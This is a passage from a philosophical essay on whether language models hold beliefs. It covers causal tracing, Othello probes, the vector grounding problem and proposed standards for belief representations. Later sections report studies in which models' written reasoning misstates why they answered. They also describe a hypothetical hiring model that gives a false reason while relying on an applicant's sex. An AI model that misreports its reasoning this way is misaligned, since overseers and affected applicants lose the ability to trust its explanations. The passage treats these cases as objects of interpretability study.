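In 2022, Meng and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, which Chalmers describes, on GPT-J, a model far less capable than current ones. GPT-J continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To find out which activations were responsible, they corrupted the activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer produced "Paris", and then restored the original activations in one place at a time.

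Suppose that the probability of "Paris" is 0.8 in the original run and 0.1 in the corrupted one, and that restoring one set of activations brings it up to 0.45. The restoration has recovered

(0.45 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5

or half of what was lost. Restoring activations just before the output naturally has a large effect. Meng and colleagues found that a layer in the middle of the network was also important, which suggests that it helps to supply the fact. The technique is called causal tracing.

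They then adjusted that layer until the model continued with "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. A change that affected only one sentence would not have done this, so the edit seems to have altered something like a belief. But other researchers found that the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called", and that such edits often seemed tied to particular words. For instance, the network handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

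Chalmers points out that causal tracing relies almost entirely on use, because it identifies a state by its effects on the output. This limits how much it can add to behavioural evidence. The travel advice and the missing tower are both facts about what the edited model writes, and an interpretationist who never looked inside could use them to decide what the model believes. The experiment adds the location of the mechanism and the fact that one change inside the model altered several answers together, whereas changing one entry in a lookup table would alter only one.

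Experiments from 2023 with the board game Othello test both whether a network contains information and whether it uses it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white tiles and capture each other's tiles by surrounding them. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on written records of games, and it learned to predict legal moves. They then trained probes on its activations, and the probes could detect, for example, whether square e4 held a black tile.

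A probe shows only a correlation, and correlations are easy to find in a large network. The researchers therefore changed the activations to those that would normally occur with a white tile on e4. The network's predicted moves changed to match a board with a white tile there. The activations therefore carried information about the square and also influenced the network's predictions.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a follow-up in which Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network classified tiles as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. When they intervened to flip a tile from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed accordingly.

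Here the network's activations may distinguish between interpretations that fit its outputs equally well. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between "black" and "white" and "mine" and "yours", and the legal moves are the same either way. An interpreter who sees only the moves therefore has no reason to choose between "there is a black tile on e4" and "one of my tiles is on e4". The activations support the second. A superficialist can reply that the network believes both, as a person playing black would, and that Nanda and colleagues discovered only how it stores the position. Someone who thinks content depends on inner states will see a difference in what the network represents.

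### How vectors could be about the world

An Othello network has to represent only a board of 64 squares. It is less obvious how a model trained on text could represent cities or uranium. Stevan Harnad posed an earlier version of this question in 1990, for programs that manipulate symbols. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner could go from one string of characters to another forever without finding out what any of them stood for. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for neural networks the vector grounding problem, because these networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. They ask how such lists could refer to things in the world without getting their meaning from the people who interpret them.

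Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Even if its replies are always sensible, it has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut, so it seems that only the islander gives the replies any meaning.

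Coelho Mollo and Millière answer by combining informational and teleosemantic theories. A state inside a network can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and training selected it because it does. The information can pass through a long chain of people. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any and rely on what others have said and written. A language model relies on such chains for everything.

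Their clearest case of such selection is post-training that rewards accurate answers. It strengthens whatever inside the model helps to produce them, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. The account also explains how a state can misrepresent. A state that training kept because it tracked Australia's capital fails at its function if it leads the model to write "Sydney".

They argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences, much as the Othello network predicted moves by tracking the board. They expect this only in some domains, because most text does not follow strict rules as a game does.

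If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the contents of a network's states depend on more than its outputs and users. They also depend on more than its weights, because two identical networks could have states with different functions if they were trained differently. Søgaard objects to this kind of consequence. The account also falls short of a theory of belief, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge, because it allows a state to refer to Canberra in a system that has no mind and understands nothing.

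Another proposal is to look for a match between the structure of a network's states and the structure of the world. Iwan Williams discusses several such matches in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). A 2021 study found that in some early language models, the similarities between activations for colour words roughly matched the similarities between the colours. Gurnee and Tegmark found a dimension along which activations for historical events were ordered by date.

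A match of this kind proves little by itself, because almost any structure matches many others. It could be a coincidence, or the activations might match the way people use colour words, which in turn matches the colours. Iwan Williams holds that the system must also exploit the match, doing a task better because the match is close. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain may help it plan a route because the connections between them mirror the distances between places. To test a language model, an experimenter could alter the activations for "violet" until they resembled those for "olive", then ask the model which paints to mix. If the advice changed to suit olive, the model would be using its arrangement of colours.

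In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may not match human concepts at all, because its training is so unlike a human life. Suppose a state in a medical AI assistant responds to a mixture of symptoms, billing codes and the time of day, and this mixture helps the assistant predict which patients will return. Its users would assume its warnings were about illness. An interpreter who relied on those warnings would miss what the state tracks, unless she already had a reason to vary the billing codes in her questions.

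### What would count as a belief inside a model

Belief requires more than reference. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out what an inner state would have to do to play the role of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly with models. An economist can pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, which gives them a reason to report their real opinions. A model can't receive the money, and the offer may not motivate it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, which is less true now that coding agents plan, act and respond to failures.

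They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should know the answers, the beliefs we read from the representation are mostly true.
- Coherence: they are consistent, stay the same when we reword a sentence, and extend to combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading them works for cities, numbers, people and other subjects.
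- Use: the model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, in deciding what to write.

Accuracy is close to Davidson's charity. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy to a condition closer to Lewis's version of charity because it is easier to test and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than merely reasonable ones.

No single condition is enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true sentences from false ones. The probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on the original data, which contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

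As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose that a network records how strongly a city and a country are associated in text, and that a probe has learned to treat this number as a measure of truth.

| Sentence | What the probe reads | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | High, so true | Yes |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | Low, so false | No |
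| Canberra is not the capital of Australia | High, so true | No |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia | Low, so false | Yes |

The probe correctly classifies every sentence of the kind it was trained on and misclassifies all the others, so it is right half the time overall. This failure shows only that the probe detected something other than truth, and the network might still represent truth in some other way.

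Burns and colleagues instead tried to find beliefs through coherence, which doesn't require the researcher to know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd, but a believer should not think it is both odd and even. Their probes also failed when sentences contained negations. Many properties besides truth are coherent in this way. For example, the beliefs shared by most people in Western countries may be consistent without all being true, and a network trained on their writing could easily represent those beliefs.

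The evidence on uniformity was weakly negative. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction in a network's activations that separates true statements from false ones could differ between positive and negated statements about cities. Use is the hardest condition to test, because an interpreter has to know a model's goal to say how a belief should affect its behaviour. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If an experimenter pushes the activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably relying on that belief. But a model whose goal was to get the person wet would respond differently to the same change.

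These results are from 2024 and earlier, but newer experiments still face the first difficulty. For example, Sturgeon and colleagues' 2026 probe may have tracked how likely a statement is to appear in text. There has been more progress on use, since Beckmann and Butlin's edit of a model's cache clearly changed its replies. But the edit altered a whole character, so it is poor evidence about any particular belief.

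Herrmann and Levinstein think it would not be very useful to ascribe beliefs to a model in which no representation met their conditions. An interpretationist need not agree. Herrmann and Levinstein say that many accounts of belief do not require inner representations, and that they require uniformity mainly because it helps researchers read beliefs on new subjects. If a model stored facts about cities and facts about numbers in quite different ways, its beliefs would be harder to read from its representations, but its behaviour would be no harder to interpret as long as it answered, planned and accepted corrections sensibly on both subjects.

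### When a model's words and its activations disagree

The inside of a network matters most when it seems to contradict what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job applicants and explains its recommendations. Such a model might reject a woman and say that she lacks experience, while an analysis of its activations suggests that it relied on her sex. Chalmers cites a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues found similar mismatches in real models, whose written reasoning often misstated why they gave an answer.

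An employer could discover this particular mismatch from behaviour by submitting the same application again with a man's name on it. If the model now recommends the applicant, its explanation was false, and an interpreter who took account of all its dispositions would never have accepted it. The activations here contradict one sentence the model wrote, and that sentence was only part of the behaviour to be interpreted.

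The assistant whose added mechanism overrides "Canberra" is a harder case because it answers "Sydney" in every context. Suppose a good probe shows that it represents Canberra as the capital, and switching off the mechanism makes it answer "Canberra" at once. One can draw three different conclusions.

A representationalist will say that the assistant believes the capital is Canberra and that its words misreport this. The experiment supports her, since the state carries the right information and affects the answer as soon as nothing blocks it. But while the mechanism is in place, the state never leads to a correct answer, a sensible travel plan or anything else that a belief about the capital normally produces. On Chalmers's idea of use, the case for calling the state a belief rests on what it does within the network before the mechanism reverses it, and she has to explain why that is enough.

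A defender of claim C can treat the activations as evidence about further dispositions. Nobody can test every context, and an override that seems complete may fail when someone asks in Welsh or wants to book a flight to see the parliament. Researchers may be able to find such failures by looking inside the network before anyone runs into them. Similarly, in Bellot and colleagues' hospital example, if researchers could read the AI's world model from its activations, they would not have to wait for the second drug to find out which treatment it would choose. On this view, the activations are extremely useful, but they are evidence about content only because they are evidence about what the model would do.

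This works if the override fails in some context. If it never fails, the only dispositions left to discover concern what the assistant would say after someone had switched off the mechanism or retrained the network. If a defender of claim C counts these dispositions among the assistant's possible outputs, she can say that it differs from the assistant that lost its information about Canberra in training. But what a network would say after a change to its weights depends on how its weights are arranged, so she would be relying on facts about the inside of the network. If she doesn't count these dispositions, she must accept that the two assistants believe the same thing.

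Lewis's version of interpretationism avoids this choice. As Elliott explains, Lewis withholds from the interpreter only facts about Karl's mind and about meaning, so an interpreter of a network would have its weights and activations from the start. Someone who follows Lewis can therefore say that the best interpretation fixes what the assistant believes, and that the override helps determine which interpretation is best.

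It still does not follow that the assistant believes the capital is Canberra. If only one copy had the override, that copy would believe it by the reasoning Lewis applied to the defective calculator, because the same state leads the other copies to say "Canberra". But if the company installs the override in every copy, the state's typical role is to have no effect on the answer. An interpreter might then compare the copies with earlier versions of the model, or with other models that have similar states, and her choice could change the verdict. She cannot determine from the weights alone which comparison to make.
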